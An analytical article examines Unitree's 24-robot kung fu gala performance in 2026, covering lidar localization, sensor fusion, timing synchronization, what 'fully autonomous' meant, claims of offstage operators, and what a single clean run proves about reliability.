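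Small errors in the sensors add up too. *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how a constant error in the hip angles makes the estimated path drift up or down. The study tested this by adding a three-degree error to the recording of a real walk and comparing the result with lidar. By simple geometry, such an error would make a level five-metre walk look like a 26-centimetre climb. A sliding foot also causes errors, because the calculation treats it as fixed.

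A more basic limit is that body sensors alone cannot correct a robot's estimates of its heading and its place on the stage once those estimates are wrong. The software can keep correcting the tilt estimate because the sensors detect the direction of gravity, but they have no comparable reference for heading or position. For example, a robot standing still gives the same readings at stage left as at stage right.

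Machine learning reduces the drift but does not remove it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMO*, trained a neural network to estimate a humanoid's speed and rotation from its motion sensor and joints. They tested it on ten recordings of an AgiBot robot dancing, which averaged about a minute in length. The mean position error was 33 centimetres, compared with 55 to 87 centimetres for four other methods. That is still too much error for robots that have to keep straight rows.

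Their results also show how much the training data matters. A version trained on simulations of the robot's two walking policies was off by an average of 3.4 metres on the dances. Training on simulated robots that copied a wider range of human walking, running and turning cut the error to about 0.7 metres. A network for Wu BOT would likewise have needed training on kung fu movements. The dances were gentler than these. The robot's trunk turned at no more than about 4.5 radians per second for 99% of the time, whereas the G1 wall flip described earlier peaked at 15.

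### Correcting the estimate with lidar

Lidar gives the robot an external reference, which its body sensors lack. Software shifts and rotates the lidar points until they fit a map of the stage, and the best fit gives the robot's position and heading. If the software compares every scan with the same fixed map, an error in one estimate does not carry over into the next.

Lidar is slower, however. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KILVO*, a G1's lidar delivered ten scans a second, its motion sensor 200 readings and its joint sensors 1,000. Fusion combines the fast estimates with the slow fixes, usually with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain:

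new estimate = prediction + K × (lidar fix − prediction)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance (the typical error squared) of the prediction from the body sensors, and R is the variance of the lidar fix. Suppose the body sensors put the robot 2.00 metres from the edge of the stage, with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and the lidar puts it at 2.12 metres, with a typical error of 3 centimetres. K is then 100 ÷ (100 + 9), or about 0.92, so the new estimate is 2.11 metres. The robot then uses its body sensors to update the estimate until the next lidar fix.

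Lidar, joint readings and a motion sensor can be enough to track a running G1's position well. Using only these, Gao and colleagues recorded position errors of 2.2 and 3.8 centimetres at the end of two running tests of about 40 seconds each. They measured the error only at the finish, and a desktop computer did the calculations, so the figures do not show how accurate the robot would be throughout a live performance. The published tests included walking, running and spinning on the spot, but no somersaults.

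### Why flips upset lidar

A lidar takes time to complete a scan, and ordinary methods have to correct for the robot's movement during that time. At ten scans a second, a robot running at 4 m/s moves 40 centimetres during one scan, and a robot turning at 15 radians per second rotates by 86 degrees. The lidar then measures the first and last points of the scan from very different viewpoints, and if the software misjudges the rotation, a straight wall looks curved.

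One remedy is to process each scan in shorter pieces. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Robust Lidar-Inertial Odometry*, divided scans into more pieces as the movement became more violent, and their system kept track of its position while turning at up to 21.8 radians per second. Each piece contains fewer points, though, and may not show enough of the surroundings to fix the position, so the system estimates the positions for several pieces together.

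The motion sensor can fail at the same moment. Each gyroscope and accelerometer has a maximum reading, and a hard landing may exceed it. Many fusion methods use the readings directly to predict the robot's movement, so a reading stuck at its maximum makes the prediction wrong. *Adaptive-LIO* (2025) explains that an earlier system, Point-LIO, avoids this by predicting the movement separately and using the sensor readings only to check that prediction. *Adaptive-LIO* itself detects when a reading is out of range and switches to another mode. A kung fu routine involves many impacts and frequent loss of contact with the ground, but according to *Stretch-ICP* (2026), the tests of Point-LIO concentrated on fast, smooth movement without repeated impacts or loss of contact.

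Leg odometry stops working in the air because no foot is on the floor. The software can still predict the robot's path from its take-off speed, but any error in that speed makes the predicted position less accurate as the flight goes on. If the speed estimate is off by 0.2 m/s, the predicted landing point is off by 10 centimetres after a half-second flip and by 24 to 32 centimetres after a launched flip of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. When the robot lands, the software has to start from this inaccurate position to match a new scan to the map. In a row of identical pillars or panels, it could match the scan to the wrong one.

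### Why a crowd blocks the view

Other performers block a lidar's view. A robot 45 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres away covers about 17 degrees of the horizon, so six robots at that distance can hide over a quarter of the surroundings.

The software can also underestimate how far a robot has moved if it treats neighbouring robots as scenery. When a whole row runs forward together, the neighbours stay at the same distance from the robot, just as walls would if it were standing still. The usual fix is to discard points that don't match the known stage. This is harder when the scenery changes too, and the glass floor probably added to the difficulty, because laser light can pass through glass or bounce off it at an angle.

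Unitree listed several of these problems in a company statement reported in *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo* (Tao, 2026): frequent changes to the stage layout, performers who blocked the view, interference from props and the robots' own intense movement. The company says it made its lidar algorithm more accurate and robust to cope with them.

### What Unitree says it used

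The 128-line lidar on Bo's list helped the robots keep their places. Each line scans the surroundings at a different vertical angle. If the lines covered 60 degrees, they would be about 8 centimetres apart on a wall 10 metres away, compared with 33 centimetres for a 32-line lidar. The denser scan makes the lidar more likely to pick up something useful through a narrow gap between performers.

The sensor's angle also matters. The G1 carries its lidar in its head, roughly level with the heads of the other robots and many of the children. Beams that point slightly upwards pass over them and reach the higher parts of the set. If the angle is too steep, the lidar misses the tables and other low objects.

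The second part was software that Unitree Robotics calls an "AI fusion localization algorithm". It uses AI to process the body-sensor data and combines the result with lidar data. Unitree says that, unlike traditional algorithms, it doesn't lose tracking or drift during flips. Bo also lists a "full-body state perception model", which probably processes the body-sensor data. It may estimate the robot's speed, as the network by Han and colleagues does, or detect which foot is on the ground, but Unitree has not specified its inputs or outputs.

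Unitree also claims that the algorithm processes information about the environment "hundreds of times per second". This could be true even if the lidar completes far fewer scans. The system by Gao and colleagues updates its position estimate 1,000 times a second while using only ten scans per second. Unitree's algorithm might work similarly, or it might process small groups of laser points as they arrive. In either case, the rate doesn't show how accurate the positions were, and Unitree has published no position errors for the show.

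The closest public example is *Rhythm* (2026), in which two real G1s hugged, danced and greeted each other. Its system uses a Kalman filter to combine rapid tracking from Point-LIO with regular matching of lidar points to a map made in advance. In ten trials of a greeting with nine planned contacts, the robots made 74 of the 90 contacts. Robots that each followed their own half of the greeting made 11, which the researchers attribute to accumulated drift. The comparison does not show how much localization helped, because the more successful robots had also trained together and received each other's positions and joint angles.

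A map made in advance would suit a gala, since engineers can scan the stage during rehearsals. They would have to update the map whenever the scenery moved. Unitree says the robots scanned the stage in real time, but it doesn't say whether they also used a map made in advance.

Radio beacons around the stage would be another option, though Unitree's descriptions mention only sensors on the robots. A performer in the way blocks radio less completely than laser light. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) compared radio position estimates with motion capture during robot performances. The median error was about 8 centimetres for flying robots and 11 to 15 for robots on the ground. The ground robots' estimates were more than half a metre off in 2% to 6% of the samples, which would be about one robot in a group of 24 at any given moment.

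### Returning to the mark during a move

Unitree Robotics' fine-tuned models correct a robot's position during its moves. If the robot instead finished its kicks and then walked back to its mark, the audience would see the correction. The company says these models and the new localization stopped errors from building up over long sequences.

Published motion-tracking methods suggest how such a correction could work. They already reward a policy for staying close to the reference motion, so it can learn to correct the robot's position if it receives the difference between the estimated and planned positions. A robot that is 16 centimetres too far to the left before an eight-step sequence can take each step two centimetres further to the right. The audience probably wouldn't notice these small changes, whereas correcting the whole distance in one step could turn a kick into a lunge.

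Robots have less opportunity to correct their position during flips, because they have to aim the take-off or correct the error after landing. In the three one-legged backflips, the robot would have to make most of the correction at the end.

A policy that follows its estimated position also needs that estimate to be accurate. An early version of Shehata's dancing robot followed false position readings and stayed upright only on a foam mat, with a person steadying it. Shehata then trained the policy with position readings that drifted, so that it learned to rely on them less. The new version danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support, but in simulation it strayed about half a metre from the reference position. That much drift is acceptable for a robot dancing alone, but the gala robots moved in tight formation and needed position readings accurate enough to rely on.

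### What the central system does

The robots are coordinated by a system Unitree calls "cluster control". Unitree staff told Huanqiu that the system automates the process from arranging moves and designing formations to scheduling the robots live. Bo calls it version 3.0 of a "cluster rapid scheduling system".

According to the statement Tao reports, a central control station sends each robot its path across the stage and its sequence of moves. The robot works out where it is, carries out the moves and monitors itself. If it strays, it can recover and rejoin the formation.

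It makes sense to run balance control on the robot, because a 50-millisecond radio delay would last two or three cycles of a policy that issues commands 50 times a second. A late message about the next formation does little harm if the robot already has the plan for the next few seconds. Sending the plan also takes little data. A time, two coordinates and a heading, sent 50 times a second to 24 robots, come to less than 20 kilobytes a second at four bytes per number. Engineers could also load the entire plan before the show. Unitree has not disclosed how much it sent in advance, how often it sent updates or what a robot does if the connection fails.

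The planning itself is harder at a run. Friction limits how sharply a robot can turn:

smallest radius = speed² ÷ (μ × g)

The robots cannot turn sharp corners at 4 m/s, the top speed at which Wang said they could run along arbitrary paths. With a coefficient of friction of 0.8, a robot running at that speed needs a curve with a radius of at least two metres. On a two-metre curve, it would have to lean inwards by about 39 degrees. Stopping from that speed takes at least one metre, and realistically more.

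Rejoining a formation also takes spare speed. A robot that is half a second late on a path planned at 3 m/s is 1.5 metres behind. At 4 m/s, it gains a metre every second and catches up in 1.5 seconds. If the planned speed is already 4 m/s, it can't catch up until the others slow down. A late robot may also cross the path of one that is on time, so either the central station has to change the plan or the robots have to avoid each other. Unitree has not explained which happens.

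Unitree said it used the same cluster control platform for the Temple of Heaven video, which showed 49 G1s by Tao's count. That suggests the platform can handle twice as many robots as Wu BOT used. But the robots all performed the same movements, and the clip lasts only 40 seconds, so it is weak evidence of how well the platform manages robots that run along different paths.

### Keeping to a shared clock

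The simplest way to coordinate many robots is to give them the same clock and a timetable. If the music runs at 120 beats a minute and begins at a known time, beat 64 comes 32 seconds later. Every robot can start its kick then without hearing the music or waiting for a signal. This also avoids the delay of sound, which takes about 30 milliseconds to travel ten metres.

To set the clocks, the central station can exchange messages with each robot. The station notes when it sends a message (t1) and when the reply arrives (t4). The robot notes when it receives the message (t2) and when it replies (t3). The difference between the clocks is

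offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

For example, the station sends a message at 0 milliseconds, the robot receives it at 13 and replies at 14 by its own clock, and the station gets the reply at 7. The offset is (13 + 7) ÷ 2 = 10, so the robot's clock is 10 milliseconds ahead. The calculation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If they don't, the result is wrong by half the difference.

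After they are set, the clocks drift apart slowly. A typical quartz clock might gain or lose 20 millionths of a second every second, or six milliseconds in five minutes, so setting the clocks once, just before a short act, might be enough. Setting them again during the act would keep them closer together.

The robots in *Rhythm* use a different method. Each sends the other its phase, meaning how far it has got in the routine, and adjusts its own speed:

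speed = 1 + k × (other robot's phase − own phase)

If k is 0.5 per second, a robot that is 40 milliseconds behind performs 2% faster, while its partner slows down by 2%. After one second, the gap has shrunk to about 15 milliseconds. This works well for a hug, where matching each other matters more than keeping to a fixed timetable. In a group of 24, one late robot could pull the others out of time with the music, and none of them can slow down halfway through a flip. A common clock seems a better fit for Wu BOT, but Unitree has not named its method.

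### A tenth of a second or a few milliseconds?

Unitree's staff have given two very different timing figures. Lian Yingying told CGTN that the team refined each move to within 0.1 seconds of the music and the human performers. A technician told Huanqiu that the cluster system kept dozens of robots synchronized at the "millisecond level", and Unitree's blog post makes the same claim, according to Live Science. The company's press release mentions "ultra-low latency" but gives no number.

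The figures can both be true if they measure different things. Lian's is for how closely the finished choreography fitted the music and the students, who had no electronic clock and would not have moved at exactly the same moment every time. The millisecond figure more plausibly refers to the robots' clocks, or to when they began their programmed moves. "Millisecond level" could also mean one millisecond or several tens.

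It probably doesn't describe when hands and feet reached their positions. A policy that issues commands 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds between them, so two robots with perfectly matched clocks could still start up to 20 milliseconds apart if their control cycles were not aligned. Small physical differences add to that gap. If one robot takes off for a flip at 2.5 m/s and another takes off 5% faster, the second lands about 25 milliseconds later. In video at 25 frames a second, a viewer can only see differences of roughly 40 milliseconds or more, so the uneven landings that Xiong noticed in the opening backflip were probably more than a few milliseconds apart.

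Timing matters more when the robots run faster. The table compares Unitree's stated top speed for 2026 with 0.8 m/s, the upper end of the earlier estimate for 2025.

| Timing error | Distance at 0.8 m/s | Distance at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (Lian's figure) | 8 cm | 40 cm |
| 40 ms (one frame of video) | 3 cm | 16 cm |
| 20 ms (one policy step) | 1.6 cm | 8 cm |
| 10 ms | 0.8 cm | 4 cm |
| 1 ms | 0.08 cm | 0.4 cm |

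An error of 0.1 seconds would hardly have mattered when the 2025 robots walked to their places, but a robot running at 4 m/s covers almost its own width in that time. Suppose two robots, each 45 centimetres wide, cross paths at full speed, and each may be 10 centimetres from its planned position. The plan should keep their centres at least 73 centimetres apart if their timing is accurate to 10 milliseconds, or 1.45 metres apart if it is accurate only to 0.1 seconds. Running in close formation therefore required much better timing between robots than Lian's figure implies, though errors of about 10 milliseconds would have been small enough.

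## What did "fully autonomous" mean here?

In its press release, Unitree Robotics called Wu BOT the "world's first fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance", adding in brackets "with quick cluster movement". The claim to be first therefore does not cover solo robots, other kinds of dance or slower groups. Unitree does not define "fully autonomous" anywhere in the release.

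The phrase appears a second time at the end of the passage on software, where Unitree comes closest to explaining it. Unitree credits the autonomous performance to better localization and control, which let the robots change formation quickly and accurately. It does not say that the robots chose their moves.

### Who decided what?

Before the show began, people had decided most of what the audience would see. Unitree and the directors chose the moves from a larger set that the robots had "learned to replicate", as Wang Xingxing told Cheng's interviewer. According to Geopolitechs, the director, Chi Yuhan, said the comic moments were carefully scripted. One was the drunken boxer's fall, which looked like a robot coping with an accident. Footage alone therefore cannot show whether a robot or a choreographer chose a given action.

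A script still leaves many decisions to the robot's software. Suppose the choreographers plan for a robot to kick on beat 64, on a certain mark, facing the audience, but it arrives 12 centimetres too far to the left. The software has to work out how much to shift each step and how to move every joint without falling. The choreographers couldn't have planned these corrections because they didn't know how far off the robot would be.

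The table applies this division to the whole act. A robot "decides" something if its onboard software computes it from sensor readings during the show.

| Decision | Who or what made it | How well this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves to perform | People, during preparation | Well: Wang and Chi both described the process |
| Order and timing | People, during preparation | Well for the plan, but Unitree has not explained what cued the robots on the night |
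| Path between places | People with planning software; the central system sent each robot its path | Only from Unitree, which has not said whether paths changed during the show |
| Balance | The robot | Almost certain, because no person could react fast enough |
| Position correction | The robot | Only from Unitree, though the formations in the broadcast fit its account |
| Reaction to a partner's blow | Probably the robot, within a planned exchange | Partly: CGTN reported compliant control, but Unitree has not published its method |
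| Stopping after a fault | Unknown: the robot, the central system or a person | Unitree has not said |

A Unitree technician told Huanqiu that the central system automates the arrangement of moves. The technician probably meant that it turned the choreographers' ideas into separate programs for 24 robots, since people spent so much of the preparation choosing the moves and arranging the story. It is possible, though less likely, that the technician meant software composed part of the routine.

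A robot can react to a partner's blow in two ways. With compliant control, its arm gives way and then recovers. It could also choose a different move, such as blocking high when the student strikes high instead of low. A robot that only followed its plan would still block low and be hit. There is no good evidence that the gala robots could change their moves in this way.

The last row matters most for safety. In the published OmniXtreme tests, protective systems sometimes shut a G1 down after a hard landing. On stage, a shutdown would leave the robot lying in the path of other running robots. Unitree has said that a robot that strays can recover and rejoin the formation, but it has not said what would stop a fallen robot from getting up while a child was standing over it.

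### Unitree's reading: nobody steered the robots

Unitree uses "fully autonomous" the same way Chinese robot contests do. The Chinese term in Bo's report on the gala is 全自主 (*quán zìzhǔ*), literally "fully autonomous". Xie Zefeng's essay *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* ("Throwing away the remote control is the final hurdle for embodied intelligence"; Xie, 2026) describes how the humanoid robot games in Beijing use the term. In 2025, most events let teams choose between remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy. In 2026, 23 of the 30 events required full autonomy.

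People choose the race and the route for a fully autonomous runner at these games. Teams mounted a lidar on the robot's head and made a 3D map of the stadium beforehand, so the robot could locate itself to within centimetres. Each G1 in Wu BOT needed a similar ability while performing kung fu on a stage with 23 others. A robot can perform a dance autonomously even though people wrote it, just as it can run autonomously along a track that people marked out.

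Organizers of the 2026 robot half-marathon in Beijing gave an advantage to robots that found their own way. Xie reports that they multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, because people steered those robots around bends, potholes and obstacles. One remote-controlled robot finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, adjusted to just under 58 minutes. An autonomous robot won in 50 minutes 26 seconds.

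People are also very unlikely to have controlled the robots' limbs, because they react too slowly. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something they see. In that time, a G1 flipping off a wall at its peak rate of 15 radians per second turns 172 degrees, and a robot running at 4 m/s travels 80 centimetres. If the gala G1s worked like those in the OmniXtreme experiments, with 29 driven joints that each received 50 commands a second, software had to compute 34,800 joint targets a second for 24 of them.

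A performer in a motion-capture suit could in principle drive many robots at once, because software can send the same movement to all of them. But the performer would have to do each flip live, and no person can match the timing of a robot coming off a launcher. A recorded reference motion can also guide all the robots, without the risk that a performer makes a mistake during the show, so teleoperating the acrobatics would have had little benefit. A person with a joystick could have steered a robot between formations, but 24 people would have had to steer 24 robots through one another at speed. That would probably have been harder than using the positioning system Unitree described.

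### The critics' reading: a script is automation

Critics accept much of this but object to the term "fully autonomous". In IDC's *Beyond the Performance* (2026), the technology analyst Franco Chiam called the robots "physically autonomous in movement" but largely pre-programmed and choreographed for the event. Geopolitechs was harsher, arguing that the robots did not need to think or adapt because they were following a predetermined trajectory.

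The critics' best argument is that self-correction is too common to count as full autonomy. A factory robot arm measures and corrects its own joint angles many times a second with nobody steering it live, yet it is a standard example of automation because people have set its task and arranged its surroundings. Wu BOT was much harder to control because a humanoid, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, can fall. But people still chose the task, and every correction served to bring the robot back to the script.

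Unitree also knew in advance what the robots would face. The stage had known floors, lighting and props, the students had rehearsed their parts, and the engineers had modelled the weapons in simulation. Other gala teams prepared in similar detail. *China’s AI Robot Spectacle Masks Harsh Commercial Realities, Experts Say* (Zhuang, 2026) cites a Beijing Daily report that an unnamed company built a full-size copy of the gala stage in an empty factory and marked the floor in one-metre squares to check that a robot's backflip landed in the right one. In *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (Liu, 2026), Liu Hong, a researcher at Fudan University's development institute, credits the robots with a breakthrough in stability and better closed-loop control, in which a machine measures the result of its actions and corrects them, but adds that the stage is a controlled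 environment.

On one view, a robot is autonomous only when it acts without a script. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at an institute for China's electronics and information industry, told Huanqiu that a robot in an unfamiliar home or shopping centre would have to take spoken instructions and break them into steps in real time. Unlike Wu BOT, it could not rely on a sequence arranged beforehand.

The robots had to adjust constantly for small errors during the routine, so Geopolitechs goes too far in describing them as simply executing a trajectory. There is no sign, though, that they had to adapt to new situations.

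### Which reading fits better?

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the performance, since both can accept that people wrote the routine and that the robots kept their own balance. Soon after the show, Gizmodo's *Chinese Kung-Fu Robots Put Western Efforts to Shame* noted that "autonomous" could mean either that Unitree had told intelligent robots to go out and do some martial arts, or that it had programmed or recorded every movement and merely refrained from controlling the robots remotely during the performance. Gizmodo added that the South China Morning Post had quoted Unitree's claim without any visible attempt to verify it.

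The second meaning is much closer to the truth, though it leaves out the robots' corrections. Unitree's claim is probably right in that limited sense. "Fully" is harder to defend, because most readers will take it to mean that the robots made all the important decisions, and people made nearly all of the artistic ones.

Whether "fully autonomous" is accurate also depends on whether it applies to one robot or to the whole group. A single G1 depended on a central station for its path and sequence of moves, so it was not fully autonomous. The robots and the station together could have run the show without live human input. Unitree's phrase describes the performance as autonomous, which fits the group better than the individual robot.

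Some of the coverage claimed more than Unitree did. Live Science repeated "fully autonomous" as fact in its opening sentence. CGTN wrote that the industry had moved from pre-programmed "puppets" to autonomous machines, even though people had also arranged Wu BOT's moves in advance. More usefully, CGTN compared the routine with the 2025 handkerchief dance, after which the H1 robots needed human help to leave the stage.

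### Were there operators offstage?

The claim that people controlled the gala robots from offstage appears to go back to Zhuang's article in California Insider, published on 20 February, four days after the show. California Insider is part of Epoch Media Group, whose outlets are strongly critical of the Chinese government. That stance and Unitree's commercial interest are reasons to check both the article's evidence and the company's claims.

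The first of Zhuang's three pieces of support is a list of stage conditions that includes "human operators offstage" along with flat floors and fixed lighting. Zhuang names no source for the list and does not explain what the operators did.

The second is a statement by Frank Tian Xie, a business professor at the University of South Carolina Aiken, that people operated some of the robots by remote control. He does not say which. Four companies appeared in the gala, in acts from kung fu to comedy, so the statement could be true of another act but not of Wu BOT. The article gives no sign that Xie had seen the equipment or spoken to anyone who worked on the show.

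The third is footage "circulating online" in which a backstage operator with a controller followed each robot. Zhuang does not link to the footage or say when or where it was filmed. The sentence follows accounts of mishaps at a trade show and two races in 2024 and 2025, including one in which a Unitree H1 ran into a person while operators were handing over the remote control, so it may describe those events. Xie Zefeng writes that people with controllers ran behind nearly every robot in the 2025 half-marathon, and that critics mocked it as a contest for remote-controlled cars. The word "backstage" suggests a show, but not necessarily the gala.

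Even clear footage of a person with a controller beside the gala stage would not settle the matter, because controllers have several uses:

| What the person does | What the robot still does | Compatible with Unitree's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches, with an emergency stop in hand | Everything, unless the person stops it | Yes |
| Starts the act or a section of it | Everything after the signal | Yes, if the signals are few and planned |
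| Steers with a joystick | Balance and leg movements | No |
| Moves their own limbs for the robot to copy | Balance, and fitting the movement to its body | No |

Contest operators mostly use the middle two. According to Xie Zefeng, they send high-level commands, such as to go forward or switch mode, and the robot moves its own legs. Xie also describes one or two operators behind the robots with controllers in running, jumping and weightlifting events. So a person holding a controller isn't necessarily directing every movement, but may be choosing where the robot goes.

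Unitree very likely had staff watching the show with some means of stopping the robots. Children were working close to machines that swung staffs, and it would have been reckless not to. This is supervision, but an emergency stop can only end a robot's performance. It cannot correct the robot's course or choose its next move, and pressing it during a flip would cause a fall.

The more serious possibility is that staff were ready to take over steering if a robot got lost. If nobody did, the performance was still autonomous in Unitree's sense, but it would be weaker evidence that the system could manage without help. Unitree has not said whether staff could take over. According to Cheng's article, the robots could return to formation "without manual intervention", but this describes what the system can do and doesn't establish whether anyone intervened that night.

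### Galbot's claim for its own robot

Galbot, another company at the gala, claimed that its robot did more than follow a script. In a short film, the robot rolled walnuts in its hand, folded clothes, put sausages on skewers, picked up broken glass and took goods from a shelf. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Huanqiu that none of this was pre-programmed and that the robot made its own decisions in real time. Wang contrasted it with robots that dance or do martial arts, and said Galbot's showed a "real ability to work".

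The argument depends on how much the objects vary. A glass breaks differently every time, so nobody can record in advance where the hand should go, and the robot has to locate the pieces before picking them up. Clothes crumple into a new shape with each fold, and the walnuts' centre of mass shifts as they turn. By contrast, a G1 doing a side kick needs its own body position and the timing of the beat, and the plan includes both.

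The script required the robot to pick up glass and fold clothes, but the robot decided how to do it, if Wang He's account is right. The gala G1s appear to have decided less than that.

The evidence for it is also weaker in one respect than the evidence for Wu BOT, because a film can leave out failed takes and any human help. Huanqiu reports that Goldman Sachs concluded after the gala that the shows demonstrated major progress in hardware and whole-body control, but that the robots' real AI capability still needed verification. Wang He made his claim in response, but Galbot published no trial data with it to provide that verification.

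### Unitree's fighting robots

On 7 September 2026, Unitree released a video of humanoids that it says do choose their actions, fighting under the control of a model called UnifoLM-X2-1.0. *首次实现全自主搏击* ("Fully autonomous fighting achieved for the first time") (Shen, 2026) reports that the robots punched, blocked, dodged and switched between attack and defence without remote control or a preset script.

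Shen describes UnifoLM-X2-1.0 as a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A robot with a world model uses the current scene to predict the effects of its possible actions and the opponent's likely reply, then chooses an action based on those predictions instead of following a reference motion. For example, if the opponent steps back, the robot can predict that a punch would now miss and choose a different action.

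Wang Xingxing said at a forum on 5 November that two robots now fight fully autonomously, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). Their model makes decisions directly from live images. They have a dozen to about 20 actions, and Wang said they could in theory load hundreds or even thousands after training.

That is fewer than the few dozen moves in Wu BOT, but any of the fighters' actions can follow any other. With 12 actions, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible sequences of ten, and with 20 there are about 10 trillion. In Wu BOT, each robot had one planned sequence. The number of moves a robot can perform is therefore a poor measure of how much it decides.

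People still limited the fight by choosing the set of actions, the aim and the opponent, which was another robot. But the robot, rather than people, chose its next action, so the first two rows in the table of decisions would move from people to the robot.

Yicai quotes Unitree describing the fight as the first "fully autonomous" humanoid fighting driven in real time by a world model. Unitree used the term in February for robots that followed a choreography and in September for robots that chose their own punches. It also presented real-time planning and decision-making as a breakthrough. In February, Unitree did not advertise the gala robots as choosing their own moves, though it would have had good reason to if they had been doing so.

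The fighting claim also comes from the company. A video does not show how many fights the team recorded, how often a robot picked a sensible action or whether anyone intervened between rounds. Shen quotes Wang as saying in August that a robot's model introduces an error each time it takes in information and produces an action, which lowers success rates everywhere.

That helps explain why the directors would not have wanted this kind of autonomy in Wu BOT. A student who dives over a staff needs to know where the staff will be. A robot that chose its own blows would have been a much more dangerous partner, and it would not have kept time with the music.

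### What would settle the claim?

Unitree could settle the narrow question of whether anyone steered the robots by publishing records it may already have. The most useful record would be a log of every message sent to each robot during the act, with the time and sender. A few start signals and planned paths would support Unitree's account, while a stream of speed and direction commands from a handheld controller would contradict it. Unitree could also list the controllers in use and how many times anyone pressed a stop button.

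Whether the robots corrected themselves could be checked from a log of each robot's planned position, estimated position and joint commands. If a robot was 10 centimetres off before a sequence and 2 centimetres off afterwards, with no outside command in between, it made the correction itself. Comparing the broadcast with a rehearsal would also help, because the plan should be the same in both, but the corrections should vary with the errors.

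Logs come from the company, so an independent observer should also watch the robots perform with every handheld steering control switched off and only the emergency stop left working. Small changes to the routine would then show how far the autonomy went:

| Change | Robot that replays its plan without locating itself | Robot that corrects itself but keeps to the script | Robot that chooses its actions |
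|---|---|---|---|
| It starts 30 cm off its mark | Stays about 30 cm off or drifts further | Returns to the mark | Returns, if the mark still matters |
| Its partner strikes half a second late | Blocks at the planned time | Blocks at the planned time | Waits for the blow |
| Its partner strikes high instead of low | Blocks low | Blocks low, and its arm yields if hit | Blocks high |
| A dummy stands in its running path | Runs into it | Runs into it, unless it also detects obstacles | Stops or goes around |

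Based on Unitree's description, the gala robots belong in the third column. The dummy test would be the most informative, because the company has explained how the robots used lidar to locate themselves but not whether they would have stopped for a child who was out of position. Moving a vaulting table by 20 centimetres would be a similar test, since a robot that tracked only its own position on a map of the stage would jump at the table's old location.

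Observers would need to repeat each test many times, since a robot might return to its mark once by luck. Unitree has not published any such tests or logs.

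## What does the routine show about reliability and work off the stage?

Wu BOT was a single live performance, and some simple probability shows how much one such run can prove about reliability.

### What one clean run can prove

In the OmniXtreme trials, real G1s landed 53 of 55 flips, or 96.4%. Suppose 24 robots each do one flip at that success rate, and one robot's failure has no effect on the others. The chance that all 24 land is

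0.964²⁴ ≈ 0.41

At that rate, at least one robot would fail the opening backflip in most performances. The whole act is much more demanding. Unitree's prospectus confirms that there were 24 G1s, so assuming each did ten difficult moves, the group had to complete 240.

| Success rate per move | All 24 robots land one flip | No failure in 240 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 79% | 9% |
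| 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 99.98% | 99.5% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of a faultless act, each move can fail only about once in 4,700 attempts, whereas the OmniXtreme robots failed about one flip in 28.

The estimate for the group flip depends heavily on the assumption that the robots fail independently. The gala robots shared a stage and probably ran the same software, so one bug or slippery patch could have brought down several of them. Shared causes make it more likely that many robots fail together, but also that none fail. If all 24 robots always succeeded or failed together, the group flip would work 96% of the time, not 41%.

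The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the success rate per move from the performance. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) reports that the investment bank's analysts judged the physical execution flawless. If the robots really completed 240 moves without a failure, their success rate per move was almost certainly higher than 96.4%, because at that rate such a run would happen about once in 7,000 performances. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with any rate above 98.8%. Wu BOT is therefore good evidence that its moves were more reliable than the flips in the published trials.

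The gala performance is much weaker evidence that Unitree could repeat the whole act on demand. If each move succeeded 98.8% of the time, only about one performance in 20 would be clean, and the gala could have been that one. The robots would need 59 clean performances in a row to show, with the same confidence, that at least 95% of performances are clean.

### How rehearsal raises the odds

Unitree needed a reliability rate around 99.98% only on one stage, on one night. OmniXtreme varied the simulated floor widely so that one policy could cope with many surfaces. A gala team can measure the actual floor with the actual shoes and train mostly for that, so the robots can move less cautiously.

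The team could also replace unreliable moves. Suppose nine of the ten moves work 99.9% of the time and the tenth works 96% of the time. The chance that all 24 robots complete every move is only 30%. If the choreographers replace the tenth move with one that works 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 79%. They could instead give the risky move to fewer robots. If only four robots did it, all four would succeed 85% of the time. In the gala routine, only some of the G1s did the wall flip.

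Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied intelligence centre at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, told Huanqiu that a controlled environment and repeated tuning can raise a show's success rate. In Liu's view, the gala mostly proved that robots can perform such moves, while employers want to know whether the robots are worth using over the long term.

Nobody outside the production knows how high the rate climbed, because Unitree has published no failure rate from rehearsals.

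A commentator quoted in the Shanghai news magazine 新民周刊 (2026), or Xinmin Weekly, is more generous, calling the show a public, large-scale test of reliability in a setting with no tolerance for error. The pressure was real, but an engineering test of reliability needs many trials and a definition of failure set beforehand, and the gala was a single trial. The show was also an advertisement. In its prospectus, Unitree attributes part of a 53% fall in its underlying first-quarter profit to brand promotion through the gala and similar platforms.

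### Later shows and a broken leg

Unitree's robots kept performing after February, which in principle adds to the number of trials. The first later show was the Temple of Heaven video. According to the Hangzhou government's *A futuristic spectacle* (2026), the video includes leaps and flips and is labeled as live action, not AI-generated. The article concludes that the robots have proven their stability.

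A film cannot prove that the robots are reliable, because the crew can reshoot. If 50 robots each landed a flip 96.4% of the time, as in the OmniXtreme trials, about 16% of takes would be clean, and Unitree would need about six takes on average to get one. Robots with that reliability could therefore have made a perfect video in an afternoon.

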